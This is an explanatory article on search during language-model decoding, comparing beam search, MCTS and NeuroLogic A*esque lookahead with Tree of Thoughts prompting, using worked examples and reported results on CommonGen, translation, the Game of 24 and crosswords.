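# Search over partial text during generation, compared with Tree of Thoughts prompting

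## How a language model writes text and what search adds

A large language model is a neural network that takes a text and assigns a probability to each short piece that could come next. Decoding is the procedure that turns those probabilities into text. In ordinary decoding, a program picks one piece, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text, without going back to change earlier choices.

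Other procedures try out several continuations of an unfinished text, rate them, and discard the poor ones before anything becomes final. People usually use them to make the output safe, valid or faithful to some constraint. Tree of Thoughts, which researchers at Princeton University and Google DeepMind published in 2023, uses a similar process to solve problems, exploring alternative reasoning steps until one sequence of them reaches a solution. All of these are forms of decoding-time search, a convenient name for any method that scores candidate continuations before fixing them in the output.

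### One token at a time

The small piece of text is a token: a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. The early Llama models from the company Meta have a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a figure that appears in course slides from Carnegie Mellon University (CMU, 2025). The text so far is the prefix. For any prefix the model returns one probability per token in the vocabulary, and these add up to one. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the tokens before it:

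p(x₁ x₂ … xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

The upright bar means "given".

A decoding method then chooses each token using the model's probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities. The CMU slides explain that pure sampling eventually picks an unsuitable token, because there are thousands of them and their tiny probabilities add up. The common remedy is to remove the least probable tokens before drawing. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least a threshold p. The program then rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to one and draws from those tokens. Columbia University's natural language processing course, *COMS 4705*, presents greedy decoding as the extreme case, in which only one token is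 kept.

Whichever rule chooses the token, the program then commits to it, meaning that it adds the token to the output and does not reconsider it. Li, Wei and colleagues (2023) describe a generated token as "fixed and unalterable" in *RAIN*, which presents a method for keeping answers harmless. The token joins the prefix, from which the model computes every later probability. A model can write "no, that is wrong" after a wrong sentence, but the wrong sentence stays in the text and continues to affect the probabilities.

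A language model can go wrong in the first few words of an answer. *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 on the Game of 24, in which the player must combine four numbers by simple arithmetic to reach 24. The model used chain of thought, writing out its reasoning in one sequence before the answer. Around 60% of its attempts had already failed after the first three words (such as "4 + 9"), because the first step was invalid or left numbers that could no longer make 24. An early mistake does far more harm in this puzzle than in a letter or a summary, so the 60% figure does not carry over to ordinary writing.

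*Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, a survey by Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), describes a more general pattern. After a wrong early decision, the later steps tend to fit together well enough while reinforcing the error. The survey illustrates this with an equation like those used in control engineering, in which the error after the next step equals the current error times some factor, plus any new error the step adds. Old errors fade if the factor is below one and can grow if it is above one. The survey offers the equation as a way of thinking about the problem and does not claim to have measured the factor.

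### The tree of continuations

All the texts that a model could write from one prompt form a tree. The prompt is the root, every prefix is a node, every possible next token is a branch, and a finished text is a leaf. The probability of a text is the product of the token probabilities along its path. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the tree has about a billion prefixes at a depth of two tokens and more than 10⁴⁵ at a depth of ten, so no program can visit them all.

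The useful part of the tree is much smaller than the whole tree. In *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees*, Li, Zenn and colleagues (2026) note that models which have gone through the later stages of training tend to be overconfident and put most of their probability on a few tokens. After a cut such as top-p, few candidates remain at each position, and where only one remains the tree does not branch.

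Greedy decoding and sampling each follow a single path down this tree. A two-token example shows what that can miss. Suppose that only A or B can come first:

| First token | Its probability | Probability of its best follow-up | Probability of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.36 |

Greedy decoding picks token A first because its probability is 0.6 and B's is 0.4. The most probable token after A has probability 0.3, so the best two-token text starting with A has probability 0.18. A procedure that checks one more token before choosing compares this with 0.36, the probability of the best text starting with B, and picks B. Greedy decoding never produces this more probable text because it starts with the less probable token. Sampling produces it in 36% of runs.

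Judging a continuation by what is likely to follow it is called lookahead. The judgement can rest on an estimate or on a rollout, a simulated continuation that the program generates only in order to judge the prefix from which it starts. Backtracking means returning to an earlier prefix to try another branch. (The speed-up technique named "lookahead decoding" is something else: it guesses several tokens in parallel to save time and keeps only those that the model would have written anyway.)

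### Ways of searching the tree

Beam search, which dates from 1976, extends several prefixes in parallel and keeps only the best few after each step. With two beams, it gets the example above right because A and B both survive the first step. Wiher, Meister and Cotterell (2022) observe in *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* that beam search does very well in machine translation but has led to incoherent and repetitive text in story generation. A likely reason is that the most probable text is often a good translation but seldom a good story.

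More beams do not help much either. In their 2026 paper on decoding trees, Li and colleagues tested a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and chose each answer by a vote among several outputs. With two outputs per problem, beam search got 35.1% right and sampling with moderate randomness got 29.6%. With eight, beam search got 36.9% and sampling got 41.3%. The beams were probably too similar for the extra votes to help much.

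Best-of-N generates N complete answers independently, without a tree, and keeps the one that scores highest. It is the obvious baseline for any more sophisticated method because it uses extra computation without judging unfinished text. In the example, the chance that at least one of five samples is the text with probability 0.36 is 1 − 0.64⁵, or about 89%. A larger N makes it more likely that a good answer is among the samples, but *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) stresses that the method still needs a way to identify it.

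Independent samples are also wasteful because they often repeat the same openings. In code generation, Li and colleagues found that the share of repeated prefix tokens rose from about 11% to about 17% as the number of samples grew. Samples from one model also share its systematic errors. Cai and colleagues give the standard approximation that, when results are averaged, K samples with a pairwise correlation of ρ are equivalent to K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ) independent ones. Sixteen samples with a correlation of 0.3 are then equivalent to about three. The formula is only a rough guide for votes.

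Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) comes from computer Go, where Rémi Coulom introduced it in 2006. It builds up a picture of the tree by repeating four phases. Selection walks down the part of the tree explored so far, expansion adds a new node, simulation runs a rollout from that node, and backpropagation passes the resulting score back up the path and updates the averages along it. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, describe the usual selection rule, which picks the branch with the highest value of

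Q + c × √(ln N / n)

where Q is the branch's average score so far, n is the number of times the search has tried that branch, N is the number of visits to the node above it, and c is a constant. Take one branch with an average of 0.6 after eight tries, another with 0.5 after two, and c = 1. The rule gives 1.14 for the first and 1.57 for the second. The search therefore tries the second branch next, although its average is lower, because two tries are thin evidence.

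All of these methods need a scorer, which rates text. The scorer can be a rule (such as requiring a certain word), a program check (such as whether code compiles), a trained model, or the language model itself answering a question about its own draft. Unfinished text is harder to score because what matters is how the text will turn out. A value function is a scorer that estimates how good the finished text will be on average, given the prefix. If the example's follow-up figures, 0.3 and 0.9, were instead the chances that the finished text passes some check, A would have a value of 0.3 and B a value of 0.9. Before the model generates any token, the value would be 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.54.

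For reasoning, developers can also train a process reward model (PRM) to score the individual steps of a chain of thought. The model writes a chain of thought straight through, without search, but the steps are natural places to branch. Tree of Thoughts branches there and calls each step a thought, meaning a coherent piece of text that serves as one step towards a solution.

A bad scorer can make search worse than no search. Niu and colleagues list noisy evaluators that cut promising branches among the typical failures, and Wei and colleagues describe cases in which extra search lowers accuracy because it favors texts that the scorer overrates. They find search most effective when the finished text can be checked reliably. In mathematics and programming, where a numeric checker or a unit test can verify the answer, studies of MCTS-based methods routinely report gains of 10 to 40% over greedy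 decoding. In open-ended writing, the gains over good ordinary decoding are typically marginal. By this account, search for safety starts at a disadvantage because harmlessness has no comparable check.

### One design space or several kinds of method

Surveys published in 2026 tend to treat these methods as one subject. Wei and colleagues describe inference as search through partial reasoning states and propose a "Unified Design Space" with three dimensions: the shape of the search, the signal used to evaluate it, and the rules that guide it. Cai and colleagues use a single loop in which a controller decides at each step whether to commit, verify, branch, roll back or abstain. Niu and colleagues treat search as one of several ways to use more computation with a fixed model, along with longer reasoning, best-of-N and voting.

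Researchers who propose a particular method distinguish it from similar ones. Yao and colleagues grant that Tree of Thoughts resembles A*, a classical search algorithm that adds the cost of the path so far to an estimate of the cost still to come. They also call it related to NeuroLogic A*esque decoding, a 2021 method that looks ahead while generating sentences, but they hold that the older method is limited to sentence generation, whereas theirs is for complex problems with many steps. In the RAIN paper, Li and colleagues write that their method differs from Tree of Thoughts in both the problem it addresses and its mechanism of lookahead and backtracking. The 2026 paper on decoding trees distinguishes its method, which uses only next-token probabilities, from Tree of Thoughts, which needs extra calls to the model to evaluate each branch.

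Some of this is expected in related-work sections, which have to show how a new method differs from earlier ones. But the surveys also cover less than their terms suggest. The main text of Wei and colleagues' survey covers Tree of Thoughts but not RAIN or NeuroLogic A*esque. Cai and colleagues classify Tree of Thoughts as search and rollback, but constraints that act during decoding as validation. All the methods use a set of partial texts, a scorer and a rule for what to keep. That description is accurate but not very informative, since it also fits the beam search of 1976.

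### Five questions

Five more specific questions bring out how the methods differ.

1. What is the search for? It may look for the most probable text, a text that meets a constraint, a harmless reply or a correct answer. Two methods with the same algorithm can differ completely here.

2. How large is the unit of search? It ranges from a single token through a block of tokens to a whole reasoning step. Wei and colleagues describe the trade-off: small units allow finer guidance but multiply the branches and the cost, while large units keep the tree small and make the feedback less precise.

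3. Who scores it? A rule or a program check is cheap and hard to fool within its scope. A trained model or the language model itself can judge things that no rule captures, and can also be wrong about them.

4. What does backtracking undo? In some methods it drops only simulated text, which was never part of the output. In others it deletes text that the model had already written as its answer, which makes a difference if a user is watching the reply appear.

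5. What does the method return, and at what cost? The result can be one finished text, or just a changed set of probabilities from which the program draws the next token.

Wei and colleagues suggest a rough count of the arithmetic operations a method uses. The model that writes and the model that scores each use about 2 × P × T operations, where P is the number of parameters in the model and T is the number of tokens it processes. Any outside check, such as running tests, adds its own operations. Suppose a method writes four candidates of 50 tokens for every 50 tokens it keeps, and a second model of the same size reads each candidate once. The two models then process 400 tokens where plain decoding would process 50, so the method uses eight times as many operations, not counting those for the scorer's own instructions.

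## Looking ahead to meet wording constraints (NeuroLogic A*esque)

In the CommonGen benchmark, a language model must write one natural sentence containing three to five given everyday words. Given "car", "snow" and "drive", it could write "the car drove through the snow", since any inflected form counts. A simple program can check that all the words appear. Writing the sentence one token at a time is harder, because an early choice can leave no natural place for a missing word. The same problem comes up when a translation must use a company's fixed terminology, or when a report must mention every entry in a table.

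Suppose a beam search that keeps two prefixes has reached "She drives her car in the" and must still include "snow". If the model's most probable next words are "summer", "morning" and "winter", in that order, the search keeps the first two and drops "winter", the word most likely to lead to "snow". The two remaining prefixes can then include "snow" only in an odd sentence, and may never include it.

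One remedy is to reward prefixes for the required words they contain, as *NeuroLogic Decoding* (2021) does. This variant of beam search accepts any combination of required and forbidden phrases, joined by "and" and "or", and its running time grows at the same rate as ordinary beam search. It also gives partial credit, so if the text must contain "apple tree", a prefix that ends in "apple" scores higher. But if the text must contain "snow", a prefix that ends in "winter" gets no credit, because "winter" is not the beginning of "snow".

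### Adding an estimate of the future

Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2021), in *NeuroLogic A*esque Decoding*, extended this method with an estimate of what is likely to come next.

The idea comes from A*, the 1968 algorithm that adds the cost so far to an estimate of the cost to come. On a map, a town 50 km along the way with 100 km to go therefore beats a town 30 km along with 150 km to go. For text, higher scores are better, and the rule becomes

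f = s + h

where s is the logarithm of the probability of the prefix, including the candidate token, and h is the estimated score of the text that follows. (Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities.) An exact h would require a search through every possible continuation, so the method simulates only the next ℓ tokens. When there are no required words, it uses

f = log p(prefix) + λ × log p(next ℓ tokens | prefix)

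The weight λ controls how much the simulated future counts. If ℓ and λ are both zero, this is ordinary beam search. With required words, the score has three parts:

f = log p(prefix) + λ₁ × (share of a missing phrase already begun) + λ₂ × log P

Here P is the highest probability that the model gives to a missing phrase at any position in the simulated text. The simulated text does not have to contain the phrase, because the program checks how probable the phrase would have been at each position. P is therefore a rough signal, not the probability that the finished sentence will contain the phrase.

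The table below shows the example step with made-up numbers and λ₂ = 0.25. It leaves out the probability of the earlier words because that is the same for all three candidates.

| Next word | Its probability | P for "snow" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| summer | 0.4 | 0.001 | −0.92 + 0.25 × (−6.91) = −2.64 |
| morning | 0.3 | 0.01 | −1.20 + 0.25 × (−4.61) = −2.36 |
| winter | 0.2 | 0.3 | −1.61 + 0.25 × (−1.20) = −1.91 |

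The search now keeps "winter" and "morning" and drops "summer". "Winter" ranks first at any weight above about 0.12. The search then discards the simulated text, adds only the chosen words to the two prefixes, and repeats for the next token.

The "-esque" in the name marks a difference from A*. A* keeps all the routes it has not yet extended, so it can return to one that looked worse earlier. NeuroLogic A*esque prunes like a beam search and never returns to a prefix it has dropped, though lookahead makes it less likely to drop a good one.

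### Four ways to simulate, and their cost

Lu and colleagues compared four kinds of lookahead. Greedy lookahead picks the most probable token at each step, simulating ℓ tokens per candidate for a lookahead of length ℓ. Soft lookahead simulates the same number but feeds the model a weighted blend of possible tokens at each step. Beam lookahead runs a small beam search from every candidate, and sampling lookahead draws several random continuations. For both, the number of simulated tokens grows with the number of continuations explored. With ten candidates and five tokens of lookahead, greedy lookahead simulates 50 tokens for every token it adds to a prefix, while beam lookahead of width four simulates about 200.

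The extra exploration in the sampling and beam versions made little difference. On CommonGen, human raters gave them overall scores of 2.58 and 2.60 on a three-point scale, compared with 2.59 for the greedy version, which was the fastest. Longer simulations improved the results up to about five to seven tokens and then made them worse, probably because a single simulated path poorly predicts text that is far ahead.

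### The results from 2021

Most of the experiments used GPT-2, a 2019 model that is tiny by current standards. Each cell in the table gives the result for NeuroLogic without lookahead, then with greedy lookahead. BLEU measures how much the word sequences in the output overlap with those in reference texts written by people, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Task | BLEU | Required items used (%) | Overall human rating |
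|---|---|---|---|
| CommonGen, fine-tuned model | 26.7 → 28.2 | 97.7 → 97.8 | 2.50 → 2.59 |
| CommonGen, off-the-shelf model | 24.7 → 28.6 | 96.7 → 97.1 | 2.50 → 2.70 |
| English–German translation with fixed terms | 33.4 → 33.7 | 97.1 → 97.2 | not rated |
| Restaurant-style data turned into text, 0.1% of the training data | 47.6 → 49.2 | 97.6 → 100.0 | not rated |
| Questions from keywords, no training | 11.2 → 14.7 | 90.6 → 100.0 | 2.51 → 2.76 |

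On CommonGen, lookahead improved the quality of the sentences but hardly changed how many of the required words appeared, since NeuroLogic without lookahead already included about 97% of them. Given "dog", "scrub", "soap" and "water", NeuroLogic without lookahead produced a sentence about a dog scrubbing its own paws, while the version with lookahead produced "A man is scrubbing a dog with soap and water." The off-the-shelf model with lookahead was rated higher overall than any of the fine-tuned models (2.70 against at most 2.60). These ratings come from 100 examples with three raters each, so the smaller differences are weak evidence.

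Lookahead had little room to improve translation, where an unconstrained system already used 85.0% of the required terms and NeuroLogic raised this to about 97% with or without lookahead. Lookahead helped more when a sentence had two or more required terms (96.5% against 93.7% with a weaker translation model), but the test set had only 36 such sentences. In the data-to-text task, plain beam search covered only 73.6% of the information after training on 0.1% of the examples. The advantage of lookahead shrank as the training data grew, and with 5% of the examples it raised BLEU only from 62.9 to 63.4.

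In the fifth task, the model had to continue a short story from its first sentence, with no required words. The search used only the probability of the simulated text. Lookahead raised the overall human rating from 2.32 to 2.63 for beam search and from 2.15 to 2.47 for top-k sampling. NeuroLogic A*esque won the award for best new method paper at NAACL 2022, a major conference on computational linguistics.

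### What later work added

Lookahead is slow. Zhang, Dang and colleagues (2023) timed the method on one high-end GPU in *Tractable Control for Autoregressive Language Generation*. With a GPT-2 model that had not been trained to write from keywords, generating one CommonGen sentence took 473 to 614 seconds, depending on the number of required words. With a model fine-tuned on keywords paired with sentences, it took 8.5 to 11.4 seconds.

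Their own method, GeLaTo, replaces the simulation with a calculation. They first train a hidden Markov model to imitate the language model. This is a much simpler statistical model, in which the future depends only on which of 4,096 hidden states the text is in. For such a model, a program can calculate the exact probability that the rest of the text will contain the missing words, summed over all possible continuations. In the simplest version, GeLaTo then weights each token accordingly:

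p(token | prefix, constraint) ∝ p(token | prefix) × P(constraint met | prefix and token)

GeLaTo scores each candidate token by multiplying a factor from the language model by one from a hidden Markov model. A token that would make the constraint impossible gets a probability of zero, so every finished sentence satisfies the constraint. In the GeLaTo tests, 97.9% of the sentences from the A*esque method with a fine-tuned model contained all the required words, against 100% for GeLaTo. With models trained to write from keywords, GeLaTo's BLEU score was 34.1 against 28.2 for the A*esque method. Without such training, GeLaTo led by only 29.0 to 28.6, even though it used a model fine-tuned on CommonGen sentences without the keywords, while the A*esque method used an off-the-shelf GPT-2. In that setting, GeLaTo took 13.5 to 39.3 seconds per sentence with 16 beams. With keyword-trained models,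 it was slower than the A*esque method, at 11.1 to 41.6 seconds.

In *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models*, Zhang, Kung and colleagues (2024) extended the calculation from keywords to any rule that can be checked by a finite automaton, a simple machine that reads a text token by token and then accepts or rejects it. They also showed why it is not enough to block tokens that would make the rule impossible to satisfy. If a sentence must end with "in the park", almost any opening words still allow that ending, so the model can write something unrelated and then add the phrase. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026) describes such blocking, based on the current prefix, as the typical approach in tools for structured output. Constraint checkers for programs work similarly.

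The hidden Markov model's weakness is that it retains little information about the prefix. *Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations* (Yidou-Weng, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "they fired the coach after just one". If "employee" replaces "coach", the hidden Markov model's predictions barely change, although "season" should become much less likely. The paper's method instead uses the language model's internal representation of the prefix to set the hidden Markov model's starting state. On CommonGen, this raised BLEU from 29.0 to 32.1, and every sentence met the constraint. The A*esque method scored 28.2. On a different task, reducing toxic language, the extra computation slowed generation by only 14%.

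These calculations work only if a simple statistical model can handle the rule. Simulation is more flexible because any scorer can judge the simulated text, including a trained one such as the step scorers used in mathematics. Nakshatri, Roy and colleagues (2024), in *Constrained Decoding with Speculative Lookaheads*, tested a simple version on three models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. For each token, the method simulates a continuation of every leading candidate and keeps the candidate whose continuation scores best. The share of CommonGen sentences with all the required words rose from 60.8% to 93.1% for the weakest model and from 85.7% to 96.2% for Qwen1.5-7B. They estimate that this took 8.6 to 15.4 times as much computation as greedy decoding across their two tasks, CommonGen and writing harmless replies. When a much smaller model drafted the simulations, Qwen1.5-7B still reached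 93.0% with about a third of the computation of full lookahead.

### How far to look, and the most probable text

In *On the Depth between Beam Search and Exhaustive Search for Text Generation*, Jinnai, Morimura and Honda (2023) tested whether looking further ahead helps more. Their method, Lookahead Beam Search, scores each prefix by its own probability plus the best score that any continuation of d tokens can reach, which it computes exactly, without simulation. The method is the same as beam search at d = 0 and becomes an exhaustive search for the most probable output when d covers the whole text.

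They translated the first 100 sentences of a standard English–German test set with five beams:

| Depth | BLEU | Seconds per sentence (English–French) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (beam search) | 22.7 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 23.2 | 22.9 |
| 2 | 23.2 | 53.9 |
| 3 | 23.0 | 102.7 |
| whole text | 6.0 | not reported |

In English–French translation, a lookahead depth of two was the best overall, while exhaustive search scored 2.2. The gains from shallow lookahead are small. On the full English–French test set with five beams, a depth of one raised BLEU from 35.8 to 35.9.

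Exhaustive search fails because the most probable text is often far too short. Every additional token multiplies the probability by a number below one. If a good 20-token translation has an average token probability of 0.7, its total probability is 0.7²⁰, or about 0.0008. An empty translation is more probable if the model assigns a probability of 0.001 to stopping immediately. *Investigating the Decoders of Maximum Likelihood Sequence Models* (Wang, Kuo and Katz, 2020) cites an earlier finding that a translation model gave the empty sentence the highest probability for more than half of its test sentences.

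Their own experiments show the same problem at small depths. Looking ahead made translations shorter. On one large translation task, BLEU rose from 27.50 with greedy decoding to 27.71 when the search considered two tokens at a time, then fell to 27.35 with five. They attribute this to models overestimating the probability of ending the sentence. Adding a training penalty for this error improved lookahead and made beam search more robust.

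Length is not the whole explanation, because Jinnai and colleagues found that lookahead of up to three tokens had little effect on length in their models. They point to a hypothesis from linguistics that good communication spreads information evenly across a sentence. Deeper search found more probable translations, but their information was less evenly spread, with some tokens much more surprising than others. A depth of two may have been the best compromise between probability and evenness.

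For required words, the useful lookahead was longer, at five to seven tokens. The two figures are not directly comparable, since one method simulates a single path and the other searches all paths. But the difference makes sense because a search for a sentence containing "snow" has a goal besides probability, and an empty sentence does not meet it.

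## Searching over steps of reasoning (Tree of Thoughts)

A search for a sentence containing "snow" can score each candidate word by how probable it makes "snow", but a puzzle has no similar signal. In the Game of 24 with the numbers 4, 9, 10 and 13, the openings "4 + 9" and "13 − 9" read equally naturally, but only the second can lead to 24. Telling them apart requires some arithmetic with the remaining numbers.

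Yao and colleagues designed Tree of Thoughts for problems like this. They took their model of problem solving from Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who in the 1950s began writing programs that imitate human reasoning. In this model, a person solves a problem by searching a tree. Each node is a partial solution, each branch is an operation that changes it, and rules of thumb, called heuristics, suggest which branch to try. A chain of thought follows only one path through the tree.

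Yao and colleagues also borrow psychology's distinction between fast, automatic thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. They compare ordinary token-by-token generation to the fast kind and present tree search as a deliberate process on top of it. The paper's subtitle, *Deliberate Problem Solving with Large Language Models*, refers to this distinction, but the algorithm does not depend on it.

### Four choices

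A state in Tree of Thoughts is a prefix containing the problem and the thoughts written so far, and it always ends with a complete thought. To apply the method to a new problem, a developer has to make four choices.

The first decision in Tree of Thoughts is how to split the problem into thoughts. A thought should be small enough for the model to propose several good, different ones, and large enough for it to judge whether the thought helps solve the problem. The model usually can't judge whether a single token helps, and it can't write a whole book coherently in one go.

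The program can sample candidate thoughts by running the same prompt several times independently. Yao and colleagues recommend this for long thoughts, such as paragraphs, because independent runs will then differ. Alternatively, the program can ask the model to propose several thoughts in one list. This suits short thoughts, such as single equations, where independent runs would often repeat each other.

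The developer must also decide how the language model will evaluate states. The model can give each state a value, such as a number from 1 to 10 or a label like "sure" or "impossible", or it can compare several states and vote for the best. Voting suits qualities that are hard to score, such as whether a passage is coherent. With either method, the program can prompt the model several times and combine the answers, which makes the evaluation more consistent but takes more computation.

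The last choice is the search algorithm. Yao and colleagues used two simple ones and left A* and MCTS for later work. Their three test tasks combine the options differently:

| | Game of 24 | Creative writing | Crosswords |
|---|---|---|---|
| One thought | an equation | a writing plan | a word for one clue |
| Generation | propose | sample | propose |
| Evaluation | value | vote | value |
| Search | breadth-first, keeping 5 | breadth-first, keeping 1 | depth-first |

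### The two algorithms

Breadth-first search extends all its surviving states by one thought at a time:

1. Start with a set that contains only the problem.
2. For each state in the set, generate up to k next thoughts, and attach each one to a copy of the state.
3. Evaluate all the new states.
4. Keep the b states with the highest values and discard the rest.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a fixed number of rounds, then write the answer from the best state.

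Depth-first search follows one line of reasoning as far as it can:

1. Generate candidate thoughts for the current state and sort them, most promising first.
2. Evaluate the next candidate on the list. If its value is at or below a threshold, drop it, along with everything that could have followed from it, and move on to the one after it.
3. Otherwise move to the new state and start again from step 1.
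4. At the maximum depth, record an answer.
5. When a state has no candidates left, return to the state before it and continue down that state's list.

The program around the model runs the search. It calls the model only to suggest a step or to judge a state, in separate requests that do not need to mention the tree. The model needs no extra training.

### The Game of 24 on 4, 9, 10 and 13

The program gives the model the four numbers and prompts it for possible next steps. The model returns a list of equations, each with the numbers that would remain, such as "4 + 9 = 13 (left: 10 13 13)". The program then prompts the model three times for each set of remaining numbers to judge whether those numbers can still reach 24, and the model answers "sure", "maybe" or "impossible" each time.

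To turn the labels into a ranking, the program needs numbers. Suppose "sure" counts as 2, "maybe" as 1 and "impossible" as 0, a conversion that Sharon (2026), in *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem*, gives as an example. With made-up ratings, four of the candidates might score as follows:

| First step | Numbers left | Ratings | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 − 9 = 4 | 4, 4, 10 | sure, sure, maybe | 5 |
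| 10 − 4 = 6 | 6, 9, 13 | sure, maybe, maybe | 4 |
| 9 + 10 = 19 | 4, 13, 19 | maybe, maybe, maybe | 3 |
| 4 + 9 = 13 | 10, 13, 13 | impossible, impossible, impossible | 0 |

The last row is an example from Yao and colleagues' paper. The model tries (13 − 10) × 13 = 39 and 10 + 13 + 13 = 36, then outputs the conclusion that the numbers are too big. The conclusion is correct, but two attempts do not prove it.

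If the search kept only two states, it would continue from the first two rows. From 4, 4 and 10, the model can propose 10 − 4 = 6, and from 6, 9 and 13, it can propose 13 − 9 = 4. Both steps leave 4 and 6. The third step is 4 × 6 = 24, and the model writes the answer as (13 − 9) × (10 − 4) = 24.

The example also shows two weaknesses of the search. It dropped 9 + 10 = 19, although this leads to a solution (19 − 13 = 6 and 4 × 6 = 24). That did no harm here because better-rated states also led to 24. The two surviving paths reached the same pair of numbers in a different order, so one position took up two places in the set. Sharon lists reliably detecting such duplicates as an open problem, because in most tasks the program works only with text, and it is hard to determine whether two texts describe the same situation.

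The tree has only 3,888 paths. Four numbers form six pairs, and each pair gives a sum, a product, two differences and two quotients, so there are 36 possible first steps, each followed by 18 possible second steps and then 6 third steps. A short conventional program can try every path almost instantly. A smarter search could skip most of them. *Novelty-based Tree-of-Thought Search for LLM Reasoning and Planning* (2026) describes a rule that ignores states with nothing new in them, which could prune 88.2% of states on average. Since the puzzle can be solved without a language model, its use is to test whether a model can propose and judge steps well enough to guide a search.

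### Results on the Game of 24

Yao and colleagues took 1,362 puzzles from a website that ranks them by how long people take to solve them, and tested GPT-4 on the 100 puzzles ranked 901 to 1,000. These are relatively hard by that ranking, but a dataset page on Hugging Face lists a human success rate of 80 to 90% for that part of the list, with typical solving times of 10 to 15 seconds.

| Method (GPT-4, May 2023) | Puzzles solved |
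|---|---|
| Direct answer | 7.3% |
| Chain of thought | 4.0% |
| Most common answer among 100 chains | 9.0% |
| Direct answer, then up to 10 corrections | 27% |
| Best of 100 direct answers | 33% |
| Best of 100 chains | 49% |
| Tree of Thoughts, keeping 1 state | 45% |
| Tree of Thoughts, keeping 5 states | 74% |

The best-of-100 rows count a puzzle as solved if any of the 100 answers is right. This is fair here because a program can check the arithmetic. Best-of-100 is also the comparison that matters, because the gap between 74% and 4% mostly reflects how little computation a single chain uses.

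If each chain had the same 4% chance on every puzzle, 100 chains would solve 1 − 0.96¹⁰⁰, or about 98%, of the puzzles, but they solved 49%. So the puzzles must differ widely in difficulty, and for about half of them GPT-4 practically never found a solution by writing from start to finish. Tree of Thoughts solved some of these because it made the model list several first steps and examine each one. Even when it kept only one state after each step, it solved 45% of the puzzles, nearly as many as 100 complete chains did.

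The exact figure of 74% is less certain. The same team solved 69% in a rerun, recorded on the code page for Princeton NLP's *tree of thoughts llm*, and attributes the difference to randomness in GPT-4's output. That explanation is plausible, because a result near 74% on 100 puzzles has a standard error of about four points. The lead over the best of 100 chains is several times larger than that error.

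*MDToC* (2025) shows the same pattern in newer models. GPT-4o solved 9% of the puzzles with a chain of thought and 88% with Tree of Thoughts, and GPT-4o-mini went from 3% to 56%. Both models still answer without reasoning at length first. *TSLM* (2026) reports 100% on the puzzle from a model trained to write out the whole search tree in its own text.

### What it costs

Tree of Thoughts generated about 5,500 tokens per puzzle, fewer than the 6,700 for 100 chains, but it cost $0.74 per puzzle against $0.47 because every request for a proposal or a rating has to repeat the instructions and examples. *Caterpillar of Thoughts* (Azarmehr, Behnezhad and Ghafari, 2026) counts 19,200 input and output tokens per puzzle for Tree of Thoughts, which would put the input at about 13,700. For $0.74, one could buy about 157 chains, which would solve a few more puzzles than the 49% solved with 100. They would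 be unlikely to match the 74% solved by Tree of Thoughts, since the first 100 chains had already failed on half the puzzles.

The search can also be measured by its number of calls to the model. *Tree-of-Experience* (2026) reports an average of 51.7 calls per puzzle for Tree of Thoughts. Its own variant, which stores lessons from earlier puzzles and uses them to guide the search, reduced the average to 11.0 and raised accuracy by 20.4 points to 85.3%. The plain method's accuracy was therefore about 65%, lower than both figures from Yao and colleagues.

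For the writing task described below, Tree of Thoughts cost $0.32 per passage, compared with $0.07 for a chain of thought. Yao and colleagues estimated that all of the crossword experiments would cost less than $100.

### Creative writing

The second task has no correct answer. The model receives four random sentences and must write a coherent passage of four paragraphs, each ending with one of them. Tree of Thoughts samples five plans and has the model vote five times for the best, then samples five passages based on the winning plan and has the model vote again. Because it keeps only one candidate per round, the search amounts to choosing the best of five twice.

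GPT-4 graded the passages for coherence on a scale from 1 to 10. Over 100 inputs, direct answers averaged 6.19, chain of thought (writing a plan, then the passage) 6.93, and Tree of Thoughts 7.56. Some of the paper's authors also compared pairs of passages without knowing which method had produced them. They preferred Tree of Thoughts in 41 pairs and chain of thought in 21, and found 38 similarly coherent.

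The writing results are weaker evidence than the puzzle results. The judges were the same kind of model that wrote the passages and a few people who judged blind but had a stake in the outcome. The baseline scores were averages over single attempts, so the experiment cannot separate the benefit of the tree from the benefit of five tries and a vote. A much simpler method, in which GPT-4 wrote a direct answer and then revised it up to five times, scored slightly higher than Tree of Thoughts, at 7.67. Revising the Tree of Thoughts passages in the same way gave 7.91, the best result in the paper.

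### Crosswords, pruning and backtracking

The third task uses the depth-first algorithm. Each puzzle is a five-by-five grid of letters with five clues across and five down. Once a few words are in place, their letters constrain the rest. In one puzzle, the first three rows are SHOWN (for the clue "presented"), WIRRA and AVAIL. Their last letters, N, A and L, begin the fifth word down, NALED.

At each state, the program prompts the model five times for the next clue to fill in, a word for it, and a confidence level. It ranks the combined suggestions and tries the best one. Then it prompts the model to judge, for each open clue, whether some word could fit the letters already there. If the model rates any clue impossible, the program drops that state and returns to the previous one. The program runs for at most 100 steps and outputs the deepest state it reached. Within one line of search, the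 model may not change a word it has already filled in.

Yao and colleagues tested 20 puzzles and also removed parts of the method to see what each contributed:

| Version | Letters correct | Words correct | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 38.7% | 14% | 0% |
| Chain of thought | 40.6% | 15.6% | 1% |
| Tree of Thoughts | 78% | 60% | 20% |
| Same, with the best state visited as output | 82.4% | 67.5% | 35% |
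| Without pruning | 65.4% | 41.5% | 5% |
| Without backtracking | 54.6% | 20% | 5% |

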